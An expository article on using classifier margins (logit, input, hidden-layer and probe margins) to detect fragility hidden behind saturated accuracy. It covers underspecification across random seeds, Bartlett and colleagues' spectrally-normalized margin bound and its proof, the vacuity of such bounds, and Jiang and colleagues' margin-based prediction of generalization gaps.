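# Internal margins as early warnings of fragility behind perfect accuracy

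## What perfect accuracy leaves unmeasured, and what a margin is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "safe" or "unsafe" for a message. Its quality is usually measured by accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where one class changes to another. Accuracy depends only on whether each case falls on the correct side of this boundary, regardless of its distance from it. That distance is the margin, which measures how far a decision is from being reversed, in a stated space and unit.

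Leaving distance out costs little while scores are low, because the errors themselves separate good models from bad ones. It matters more at the ceiling, the point at which a score is so close to its maximum that it no longer separates the things compared. Suppose that models A and B each classify the same five items correctly, with these margins:

| Model | Margins on the five items | Correct | Correct after every margin falls by 0.5 |
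|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 6, 5, 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 5, 0.2, 6, 0.1, 4 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The disturbance could be a blurrier camera or a rephrased sentence. It takes B's two narrow margins to −0.3 and −0.4, on the wrong side of the boundary, while A's smallest margin is still 3.5. Anyone who had checked the margins beforehand could have predicted which two items would fail. The average margin would have been a poorer guide, because a model with a margin of exactly 3 on every item has a lower average than B's 3.06 but would still get all five items right.

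The example is easy because it makes two assumptions that are seldom true of real networks. First, it assumes that the margins share a common unit. Multiplying all of B's output scores by 100 would turn its margins of 0.2 and 0.1 into 20 and 10 without changing any decisions, so researchers usually divide margins by some measure of scale to get a normalized margin. Second, it assumes that a disturbance moves every item equally toward the boundary. Real disturbances have directions, and a margin can be wide merely because the model relies on a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

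### Three ceilings

People who speak of "perfect accuracy" may mean any of three scores, and each one leaves something different unmeasured.

Training accuracy is the score on the examples from which the network learned. Large networks routinely reach nearly 100%, even on randomly assigned labels. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All three had training accuracy close to 100%, but they scored 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% on new photographs. The weakest had learned from data with 20% of the labels corrupted. The difference between training accuracy and accuracy on new data from the same source is called the generalization gap. Anyone with fresh labeled data can measure it directly, so a margin that predicts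 it is a substitute for a test set.

Held-out accuracy is a model's score on data that the developers kept out of training. Public benchmarks measure it, but many no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed. For each of 60 language-model benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get a ratio $R$, then computed the index $e^{-R^2}$. Twenty-nine benchmarks reached 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors. This count depends on their error formula, which uses the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. With the usual number, the benchmarks keep nearly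 the same order, but only 18% stay in the same one of five saturation bands. Akhtar and colleagues also note that saturation may reflect real mastery of the task. When it does not, the missing information often concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives later.

Probe accuracy is the accuracy of a second, much smaller classifier. As an input passes through a network, each layer computes a list of numbers, the activations (also called the representation or hidden state). A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from those activations, without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes and used them, among other things, to find problems that a network's loss and error rate did not make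 apparent.

Probe accuracy levels off early in training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied 37 snapshots from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. The inputs were sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". At each of the 16 layers, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over the words of a sentence and trained a probe to tell the morally loaded sentence from the neutral one. Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly moved through step 36,000, although the model was still learning. A high score shows that a linear classifier can extract the property, but it doesn't show whether the model's own answers depend on it. A probe can be perfect even on a model that performs badly.

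Small test sets also make a perfect score less certain. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), six probes on the same model, one for each of six kinds of moral concern, all reach 100% accuracy at their best layer, although they pick out different directions in the activations. The test sets held only 8 to 16 examples per kind. Even 16 correct out of 16 has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 79%, and choosing the best of 16 layers biases each score upward. More test examples would narrow the interval, but accuracy would still not measure how far the examples lie from the decision boundary.

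### Equal scores, different behavior

The clearest evidence that models with equal scores can differ comes from training the same model many times with different random seeds. The seed fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so there is no reason in advance to expect one seed to give a better model than another.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this 100 times with BERT, a language model from Google. They trained it on MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On held-out MNLI data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set on which superficial rules fail.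 One such rule is to assume that a sentence implies anything built from its own words. This rule fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Across the whole category of misleading word overlap, it ranged from 5% to 55%. The runs were reasonably consistent on the other five categories of HANS.

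Models that all score 84% are tied, but they are still short of perfect accuracy. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the scores were closer to perfect. In 2018, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian trained 50 copies of a network on an artificial symbol-replacement task. The copies consistently exceeded 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% on the most variable of the unfamiliar tests.

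Some evidence suggests that the difference between the BERT runs can be detected in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models. Grouping the models by success on the word-overlap sentences gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by basin, a region of weight settings within which one can move from model to model without passing through high loss. This would be a clumsy warning method because it requires many trained copies to compare.

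D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but may behave very differently once the data change. One of their examples is an epidemic model in which early infections grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does 0.25 with twenty days. The early data cannot distinguish the two, yet parameter pairs that fit those data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

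D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in working systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and accuracy on the clean images did not reliably predict which copies would do better. In a language task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, 100 models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Yet the correlation between their choices and the actual share of women in each occupation, a shortcut the sentences did not require, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. If the training data had simply rewarded the shortcut, all the models should have relied on it to the same degree, so the spread suggests that the data did not determine how much a model would use it.

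In more recent systems too, models that score almost the same on familiar data can differ widely on new data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model using six random seeds. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, which comes from a different source. The seed that did best on the training source did worst on Common Voice. Doubling the amount of training speech and making it more varied reduced the seed's effect on gaps between groups of speakers but did not eliminate it.

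*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports the result closest to the five-item example. Le and Cao trained ten networks, identical except for the random seed, to recognize handwritten digits. Mean accuracy was 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For 100 test images per network, they tried to prove that changing the pixels by up to 0.007 each could not alter the answer. They succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The networks therefore had nearly equal accuracy but very different shares of images proven to be clear of the boundary. Part of that spread may reflect how easy each network is to analyze, because an image may be safe even if time runs out before a proof is found.

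Held-out accuracy is still useful for predicting performance elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many kinds of models on photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures and found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicts accuracy on shifted data. The exceptions included some artificial image corruptions and a tissue-classification task. This finding is compatible with the earlier evidence, because a ten-point lead on the familiar test usually helps predict which model will do better on the unfamiliar one. A margin could be useful when models tie on the familiar test and accuracy can't separate them.

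### Four kinds of margin and their cost

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the prediction is the class with the highest. The simplest margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If $i$ is the predicted class for input $x$, the logit margin is

$$m_{\text{logit}}(x) = z_i(x) - \max_{j \neq i} z_j(x).$$

Computing the margin takes one forward pass, which the network performs anyway to give its answer. Some researchers use the true class instead of the predicted one, which makes the margin negative whenever the model is wrong. That version requires labels, so it can't be used on new inputs whose correct answers are unknown.

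The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the decision:

$$m_{\text{input}}(x) = \min \{ \lVert \delta \rVert : \text{the prediction for } x + \delta \text{ differs from that for } x \}.$$

The bars stand for a chosen measure of size, often the largest change to any single pixel. This margin matters most directly for an adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to make the model err. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that computing it exactly is infeasible for deep networks. An attack algorithm that finds a change that makes the model err gives an upper limit on the margin, and a formal proof that no change below a certain size does so gives a lower limit. Le and Cao allowed up to five minutes of computing per image for each such proof, on networks with only four layers.

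Between input and output lies the hidden-layer margin, the distance from an input's activations at an inner layer to the nearest point where the decision changes. Here too the exact value is out of reach in general. Jiang and colleagues use an approximation. With $h$ for the activations at the layer, $i$ for the true class and $j$ for its strongest rival,

$$m_{\text{hidden}}(h) \approx \frac{z_i(h) - z_j(h)}{\lVert \nabla_h z_i(h) - \nabla_h z_j(h) \rVert}.$$

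The numerator is the gap in scores. The denominator is how fast that gap can shrink as the activations move, so the ratio estimates how far they must move to produce a tie. The estimate is exact when the gap changes at a constant rate, as it does at the last hidden layer, where only a linear step remains. There the denominator is the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the logit margin is the last-layer estimate times a constant. Computing the ratio takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the gradient computation also used in training.

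A linear probe has a margin of its own. For a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, and a property labeled $y = +1$ or $-1$,

$$m_{\text{probe}}(h) = \frac{y\,(w \cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

This distance is exact and takes almost no time to compute, but it requires labeled examples and a trained probe for each layer of interest. It is also the distance to the probe's boundary, not the network's. Two probes with equal accuracy on the same activations can point in different directions and so give the same input different margins.

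### What an early warning has to achieve

Two statistics are often used to judge whether such a number predicts anything. Rank correlation measures whether two quantities put a set of cases in the same order, regardless of their units. Kendall's version is the share of pairs of cases that the two quantities order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely. It runs from −1 to 1, and without ties, a value of 0.8 means that they agree on 90% of pairs. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. For yes-or-no outcomes, AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the five-item example, model B's margins can serve as a warning score, with lower-margin items ranked as more likely to fail. If only the items with margins 0.2 and 4 fail, there are six pairs of one failing and one surviving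 item. The failing item has the lower margin in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

To justify looking inside a network, an internal measure has to predict a failure that accuracy misses, and predict it better than a simpler signal does. A good AUROC alone is not enough. The standard simple signal is output confidence. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposes the highest of them as a score for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs, but cautions that this probability is misleading when taken at face value. With only two classes, it equals $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logit margin, so confidence and logit margin rank every input identically and have the same AUROC. A measure from an inner layer might still do better than confidence.

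For models that produce long answers, transcripts are another alternative to internal margins, and using them requires no access to activations. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model compared pairs of transcripts, all from correctly solved problems, to estimate how capable each model would be on harder problems. The estimates had 5.3 times less squared error than a baseline that had only the saturated scores and so gave every new model the average of its predecessors. The method was less reliable when models changed in kind, as when judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

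## AlexNet on true and random labels: why margins must be normalized

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that standard image classifiers can memorize random labels, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the labels contained anything to learn.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, looked for something that separates this kind of memorizing from learning. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both times they used plain stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. They kept the same step size and used no regularization, which normally restrains the weights. Both networks reached zero training error, but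 on new images the one trained on random labels can only reach chance accuracy, which is 10% with ten classes.

Classical learning theory often measures a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Both networks belong to the same family, so their VC dimension is the same and, like training accuracy, does not distinguish them.

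Bartlett and colleagues computed the logit margin of every training image, which is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. The distributions of these margins looked similar for the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. They then divided each network's margins by its spectral complexity, a measure of scale computed mainly from the weights. This separated the distributions, and the margins of the network trained on random labels lay closer to zero.

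### What rescaling does to a margin

Doubling the weights of a network's last layer doubles every margin without changing any decision, just like multiplying model B's scores in the five-item example. Ordinary training has a similar effect, since AlexNet's weights kept growing throughout. Raw margins of 4 in one network and 2 in another may therefore differ only in scale.

Dividing by the total size of the weights would not solve the problem, because the same function can have weights of different sizes. Most image classifiers use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. Doubling the weights before a ReLU and halving those after it leaves the output unchanged. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, use this to give all layers equal norms before they start their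 proof. If two layers have one weight each, 1 and 4, the sum of squares is 17. Changing the weights to 2 and 2 lowers the sum to 8 without changing the function. The product of the weights is 4 in both cases and doubles when the output doubles, as a unit for measuring margins should.

Bartlett and colleagues divide all of a network's margins by a single number. This normalization matters for comparing networks, but it can't improve a ranking of images within one network because it leaves their order unchanged.

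### The bound and its parts

For layers with more than one weight, the counterpart of a weight's size is the spectral norm $\lVert A \rVert_\sigma$, the largest factor by which the matrix $A$ can stretch a vector. The product of the spectral norms over all layers limits how far the outputs can move when the input moves by one unit. Any such limit is a Lipschitz constant. For a network with $L$ weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_L$ and ReLU layers, the spectral complexity is

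$$R_A = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{L} \lVert A_i \rVert_\sigma \right) \left( \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert A_i^\top - M_i^\top \rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_i \rVert_\sigma^{2/3}} \right)^{3/2}.$$

The matrices $M_i$ are reference points that the user must fix before training. Bartlett and colleagues set them to zero for AlexNet.

Their theorem concerns $n$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels, all independent draws from one distribution, and a new example from the same distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every network and every $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

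$$\Pr[\text{error}] \le \hat{R}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left( \frac{\lVert X \rVert_2 \, R_A}{\gamma n} \ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} \right).$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and $W$ is the largest width in the network, counting the input.

The term $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, including any that the network gets wrong. Because the theorem holds for every $\gamma$ at once, we can pick the best value after training. A larger $\gamma$ can put more examples below the threshold, but it shrinks the complexity term, which contains $R_A$. In the five-item example, model B has margins of 5, 0.2, 6, 0.1 and 4. With $\gamma = 0.05$, no item falls below the threshold, and the complexity term has a factor of $1/\gamma = 20$. With $\gamma = 3$, two of the five items fall below it, and the factor is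 $1/3$. To balance the two terms in one experiment in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) take the largest $\gamma$ that leaves at most 10% of the training examples below it.

The second bracket in $R_A$ is a correction factor. A spectral norm measures only how much a layer stretches the direction it stretches most, so a layer with one active unit can have the same spectral norm as a layer with a thousand. The norm $\lVert A^\top \rVert_{2,1}$ sums the lengths of all units' incoming weight vectors. The ratio of this norm to the spectral norm is 1 for a layer with a single active unit and 1,000 for the identity matrix of width 1,000, which leaves its input unchanged. If all layers have the same ratio $a$, the correction factor is $L^{3/2}a$. When the reference matrices are zero, doubling the last layer doubles the product and doesn't change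 the ratios, so $R_A$ and the margins both double.

The sample size enters through $\lVert X \rVert_2 / n$, where $\lVert X \rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. If the inputs all have length $B$, this is $B/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the complexity term takes four times as many examples.

The theorem also explains part of the random-label result. A network trained on random labels has a true error of 90%, so the right-hand side must be at least 0.9 for nearly every draw of the training set. When $\gamma$ is below all the training margins, $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is zero and the complexity term must account for almost all of the 0.9. Normalized margins therefore can't be arbitrarily wide when the labels are random. Random labels also limit these margins more directly, because two similar photographs can have different labels, and a network that fits both must change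 its scores over a short distance, which requires a large Lipschitz constant. The theorem doesn't guarantee wide normalized margins for true labels, so the wider margins in AlexNet are an experimental finding.

### How the proof works

An error count is awkward to analyze because a tiny change in the scores can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Bartlett and colleagues therefore replace it with the ramp loss, which falls gradually as the margin $m$ grows:

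$$\ell_\gamma(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & m < 0, \\ 1 - m/\gamma & 0 \le m \le \gamma, \\ 0 & m > \gamma. \end{cases}$$

This loss is 1 on every error, so its average over new data is at least the error rate. On the training set, its average is at most the share of examples with margins up to $\gamma$. Its slope is $1/\gamma$, which is why $\gamma$ appears in the denominator of the complexity term.

The Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of networks can fit noise. To define it, we assign each training example $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss and find the network in the family whose losses align best with these signs. The complexity is the average of this best alignment over all possible tosses. It resembles the random-label experiment, but it applies to a whole family of networks and involves no training. A standard result bounds the error on new data by the sum of the average ramp loss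 on the training set, twice the Rademacher complexity, and a small term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

A family of networks is infinite, so the proof needs a finite stand-in for it. The covering number at resolution $\epsilon$ is the smallest number of networks such that every network in the family has outputs within $\epsilon$ of one of them on the training data. For a single layer, Bartlett and colleagues obtain it from a sampling argument known as Maurey's lemma. They write the layer's output as a weighted average of simple matrices, each with only one weight switched on. Then they draw $k$ of these matrices at random and average them. The squared error of this approximation falls as $1/k$. If the weights have norm at most $a$, the incoming data have norm $b$, and the layer has $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs, about $a^2b^2/\epsilon^2$ draws are enough. With $2dm$ simple matrices to draw from,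 this gives

$$\ln(\text{covering number}) \le \left\lceil \frac{a^2 b^2}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil \ln(2dm).$$

The number of weights, $dm$, appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can have many weights and still be simple, as long as they are small.

The proof then goes through the network one layer at a time. With ReLU layers, the approximation error after layer $i$ is at most $\lVert A_i \rVert_\sigma$ times the error before it, plus the new error $\epsilon_i$ from approximating that layer's own weights. In a network of three layers, each with spectral norm 2, an error of 0.01 in the first layer can grow to 0.04 at the output. Repeating this step produces the product of spectral norms in $R_A$. The early layers need finer covers because later layers can magnify their errors. The two-thirds powers come from the way Bartlett and colleagues divide the permitted error among the layers.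 Dudley's entropy integral then combines the covers at all resolutions into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. Finally, the proof extends the bound to a grid of possible norms and margins, with a small part of the failure probability $\delta$ set aside for each, so that the theorem applies to whatever norms a trained network has.

The product of spectral norms can greatly overstate how sensitive a network is. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and the next triples the second. The product is 9, yet no input is stretched by more than 3. But Bartlett and colleagues prove that any bound covering all ReLU networks with a given product has to grow with that product. They don't prove this for the correction factor, so that part of the bound might be possible to improve.

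### Easier and harder datasets

Bartlett and colleagues used the same normalization to compare datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which many methods reach about 1% test error, the normalized margins were much larger than on CIFAR-10. When they gave the digits random labels, the margins fell below those on CIFAR-10 with true labels and slightly below those with random labels. Both MNIST runs used the same images, so the change must come from the labels.

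Normalized margins on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error they saw on CIFAR-100, where they had not tried to tune the network. But similar normalized margins don't imply similar accuracy on new data, since a network can learn a good deal about CIFAR-100 but nothing that helps it predict new random labels.

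During training, AlexNet's Lipschitz constant rose with the generalization gap and kept rising after the gap leveled off. Judged by this constant alone, the network would seem to be still getting worse. Dividing the constant by the margins removed this growth, and the distribution of normalized margins stabilized even though the weights kept changing.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, did not visibly improve normalized margins when Bartlett and colleagues tried several strengths on CIFAR-10. One might have expected it to widen them by holding down the spectral norms. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that such penalties improve test error only slightly. Bartlett and colleagues left open how to design a penalty that does widen the margins, and why gradient descent finds networks with wide margins at all.

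These comparisons all use density plots for one architecture, and the differences between the datasets are large. The plots show that normalized margins vary with the difficulty of a task. They don't test whether the same margins can rank ordinary networks trained on the same data, which is harder. The plots also use an earlier version of the correction factor, with the sum of absolute weights in place of the (2,1) norm, but Bartlett and colleagues report that the choice of norm had a negligible effect.

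### Earlier margin theory and a second proof

Long before AlexNet, Vladimir Vapnik introduced the idea of preferring a wide margin for linear classifiers in 1982. It became the basis of the support vector machine, which chooses the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues proved the first rigorous generalization bounds for such classifiers in 1998. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) proves the first bound with an asymptotically tight trade-off between the margin, the share of training points that reach it, the sample size and the failure probability.

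For neural networks, this line of work starts with Peter Bartlett, who argued in 1996 that the size of the weights matters more for generalization than their number. He analyzed two-layer networks, and his method inspired the layer-by-layer argument of 2017.

A year later Schapire, Freund and colleagues used margins to explain a puzzle about boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a weighted vote. The generalization gap often stays stable as each round adds another classifier, even though classical theory predicts that the combined model should eventually overfit as it becomes more complex. Schapire and colleagues pointed out that later rounds can continue to widen the margins of the vote after the training error has stopped falling. They define the margin as the weight of the votes for the right class minus the weight for the strongest wrong one, divided by the total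 weight. Doubling every weight leaves this margin unchanged, so it is already normalized. A deep network has no such obvious total, so its margins are divided by $R_A$ instead.

Neyshabur and colleagues reached a similar bound by a shorter route, PAC-Bayes analysis. This method compares a probability distribution fixed before training, the prior, with a distribution centered on the trained weights. The further apart the two are, the weaker the guarantee. Neyshabur and colleagues add random noise to every weight and calculate how much noise the network can tolerate before any score is likely to move by $\gamma/4$. For $L$ layers $W_i$, noise matrices $U_i$ that are small relative to the layers, and inputs no longer than $B$, they prove that the outputs move by at most

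$$e B \left( \prod_{i=1}^{L} \lVert W_i \rVert_\sigma \right) \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert U_i \rVert_\sigma}{\lVert W_i \rVert_\sigma}.$$

A network with wide margins tolerates more noise, so its weights need less precision and the two distributions can overlap more. The resulting bound again contains the product of spectral norms divided by $\gamma$. Its correction factor is larger than the one in the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, which both papers describe as the stronger result.

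Neyshabur and colleagues also showed that for their bound to beat one based on counting weights, the weight matrices would have to stretch inputs mostly along a small fraction of the available directions. This holds even if the product, the input size and the margin cancel out exactly. Several recent bounds build on this condition.

### The same distribution, and no attacker

The theorem assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The guarantee does not apply to photographs from a different camera or hospital, however wide the training margins are. It also concerns the average error over random draws, so it does not cover an attacker who picks the worst input near an image.

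A logit margin gives some protection against small changes to a single input. If an input has margin $m$ and the network's Lipschitz constant is $K$, no change shorter than $m/(2K)$ can alter the decision. But the product of spectral norms, the upper bound used for $K$, is usually so large that the protected distance is tiny.

In one small experiment, Bartlett and colleagues added uniform random noise at a scale of 0.15 to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins. The predicted label changed in 5.86% of cases, compared with 0.04% for high-margin images. Changes were therefore about 150 times as common for low-margin images, although the label stayed the same in about 94% of their cases. Adversarial perturbations would be a much more severe test than this random noise.

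### How loose the bound is

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it exceeds 1, because every error rate is below that anyway. The theorem's constants make it vacuous for CIFAR-10 in the setup used for AlexNet. When the norms are fixed in advance, the full complexity term is

$$\frac{72 \, \ln(2W) \ln(n) \, \lVert X \rVert_2 \, R_A}{\gamma n}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $n = 50{,}000$ and $W$ is at least 3,072. Suppose all images have the same length $B$ and the reference matrices are zero. Then no margin can exceed $\sqrt{2}\,B$ times the product of spectral norms, and the correction factor is at least $L^{3/2}$. The term is therefore at least $21 L^{3/2}$ for any $\gamma$ that a training margin can reach, whatever the weights are. That is 21 for a single layer and nearly 500 for eight layers, the depth of the original AlexNet.

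Measured values are far above this minimum. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The generalization gap was about 0.02, while the margin-normalized spectral measure ranged from $2 \times 10^{15}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{16}$. Even divided by the number of training images, 60,000, the smallest value would be about 35 billion. The measure also rose sevenfold as the later hidden layers widened from 256 to 4,096 units, while the gap rose only from 0.0191 to 0.0210.

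Li and Xu replace the norms with a count of the directions that the activations at each layer occupy. In their widest MNIST network, the activations of one 4,096-unit layer occupied only 12 directions. The resulting measure is about $5 \times 10^7$ for that network, and it falls as the networks grow. The bound depends on the square root of the ratio of this measure to the sample size. That is about 28 before constants, so the bound is still vacuous. A version that needs only the training data also depends on a condition about the unseen data that Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

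Ledent and colleagues, who call the norm-based bounds of 2017 "largely vacuous", exploit weight matrices of low rank, whose outputs vary in only a few directions. For networks of width $w$, depth $L$ and rank $r$, the number of examples their bound requires grows as $wrL^2$, compared with $w^2L^2$ for a bound that counts every weight. They tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with layers of 100 to 1,000 units. With suitable settings, their bound stayed roughly constant between widths of 300 and 700, as the test error did, while the weight-counting bound continued to grow. They plotted only the leading terms, without constants or logarithms, so the plots compare how the bounds grow but do not show that theirs is below 1. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) extends this approach to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its complexity measures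 also grow more slowly with depth and width than older measures do.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtain bounds below 1 for networks with far more weights than training examples. They measure how far the weights have moved from their starting values, which is often much less than the size of the weights. Their result covers only networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Ledent and colleagues cite non-vacuous bounds that other researchers obtained by compressing the trained network or by optimizing the bound.

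A vacuous bound could still be a useful warning if it ranked networks correctly. The contrast between true and random labels is encouraging, but *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) cautions that norm-based bounds can rank networks in the wrong order, a failure that only tests on many trained networks can reveal.

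## Hidden-layer margins as predictors of test error across many networks

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues used margins to predict the generalization gap of 756 trained image classifiers. They combined margins measured at the input and at three hidden layers, whereas Bartlett and colleagues had used only the margins at AlexNet's output.

They look at hidden layers because we can cut a network at any layer and treat the part before the cut as a feature extractor and the part after it as a classifier of those features. If margins matter for a classifier that receives pixels, they may also matter for one that receives features.

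### From activations to a predicted gap

The method first estimates the hidden-layer margin of every training image with the first-order formula given earlier. If the true class scores 3 higher than the next-best class and that gap can shrink by 1.5 per unit of movement in the activations, the estimated distance to a tie is 2. Jiang and colleagues leave out misclassified images, because their margins are negative and a later step takes logarithms.

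Next, they divide the margins at each layer by the spread of that layer's activations. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the activations on the $n$ training images and $\bar h$ is their mean, the normalized margin is

$$\hat m(h_k) = \frac{m_{\text{hidden}}(h_k)}{\sqrt{\nu}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert h_k - \bar h \rVert^2.$$

They call $\nu$ the total variation. Doubling the weights before a ReLU layer and halving those after it doubles every distance at that layer without changing the network's function. It also doubles $\sqrt{\nu}$, so the normalized margin stays the same. The total variation depends only on the activations. The spectral complexity of the previous section also corrects for scale, but it depends on the weight matrices and has to be reworked when the architecture changes, for instance when skip connections are added.

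Each layer has a distribution of normalized margins, one per training image. Jiang and colleagues summarize each distribution with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences", which are the most extreme margins within one and a half times the interquartile range of the quartiles. The smallest margin would be a poor summary because one odd image can determine it. Five statistics from each of four layers give 20 numbers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{20}$ per network, regardless of its depth.

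The last step is a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers:

$$\hat g = b + \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k \log \theta_k.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the predicted generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues fit the coefficients $a_k$ and $b$ by least squares on a pool of networks whose gaps are already known. They chose this form because it is simple, and they don't claim that the true relationship follows it.

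### The fit on 756 networks

The pool, released as DEMOGEN, has three parts. The first is 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with gaps from 1% to 35%. The second is 216 ResNet-32 models, which are 32-layer networks with skip connections, also trained on CIFAR-10 but with gaps only from 6% to 13.5%. The third is 324 ResNet-32 models trained on CIFAR-100, with gaps from 1% to 75%. Within each part, the networks differ in settings such as width, weight decay and data augmentation (training on cropped, flipped or shifted copies of the images).

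The table gives the adjusted $R^2$ of several regressions. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the gap that a regression accounts for, and the adjustment penalizes using many features.

| Margins used | Nine-layer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| All four layers, without normalization | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| All four layers, without logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
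| Input only | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Earliest of the three hidden layers | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Middle hidden layer | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Latest hidden layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Output only, spectrally normalized | 0.73 | – | – |

Jiang and colleagues also fitted the full regression to 90% of the networks and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times. The average $R^2$ on the held-out networks was 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96, so the good fit is not just due to having 20 features.

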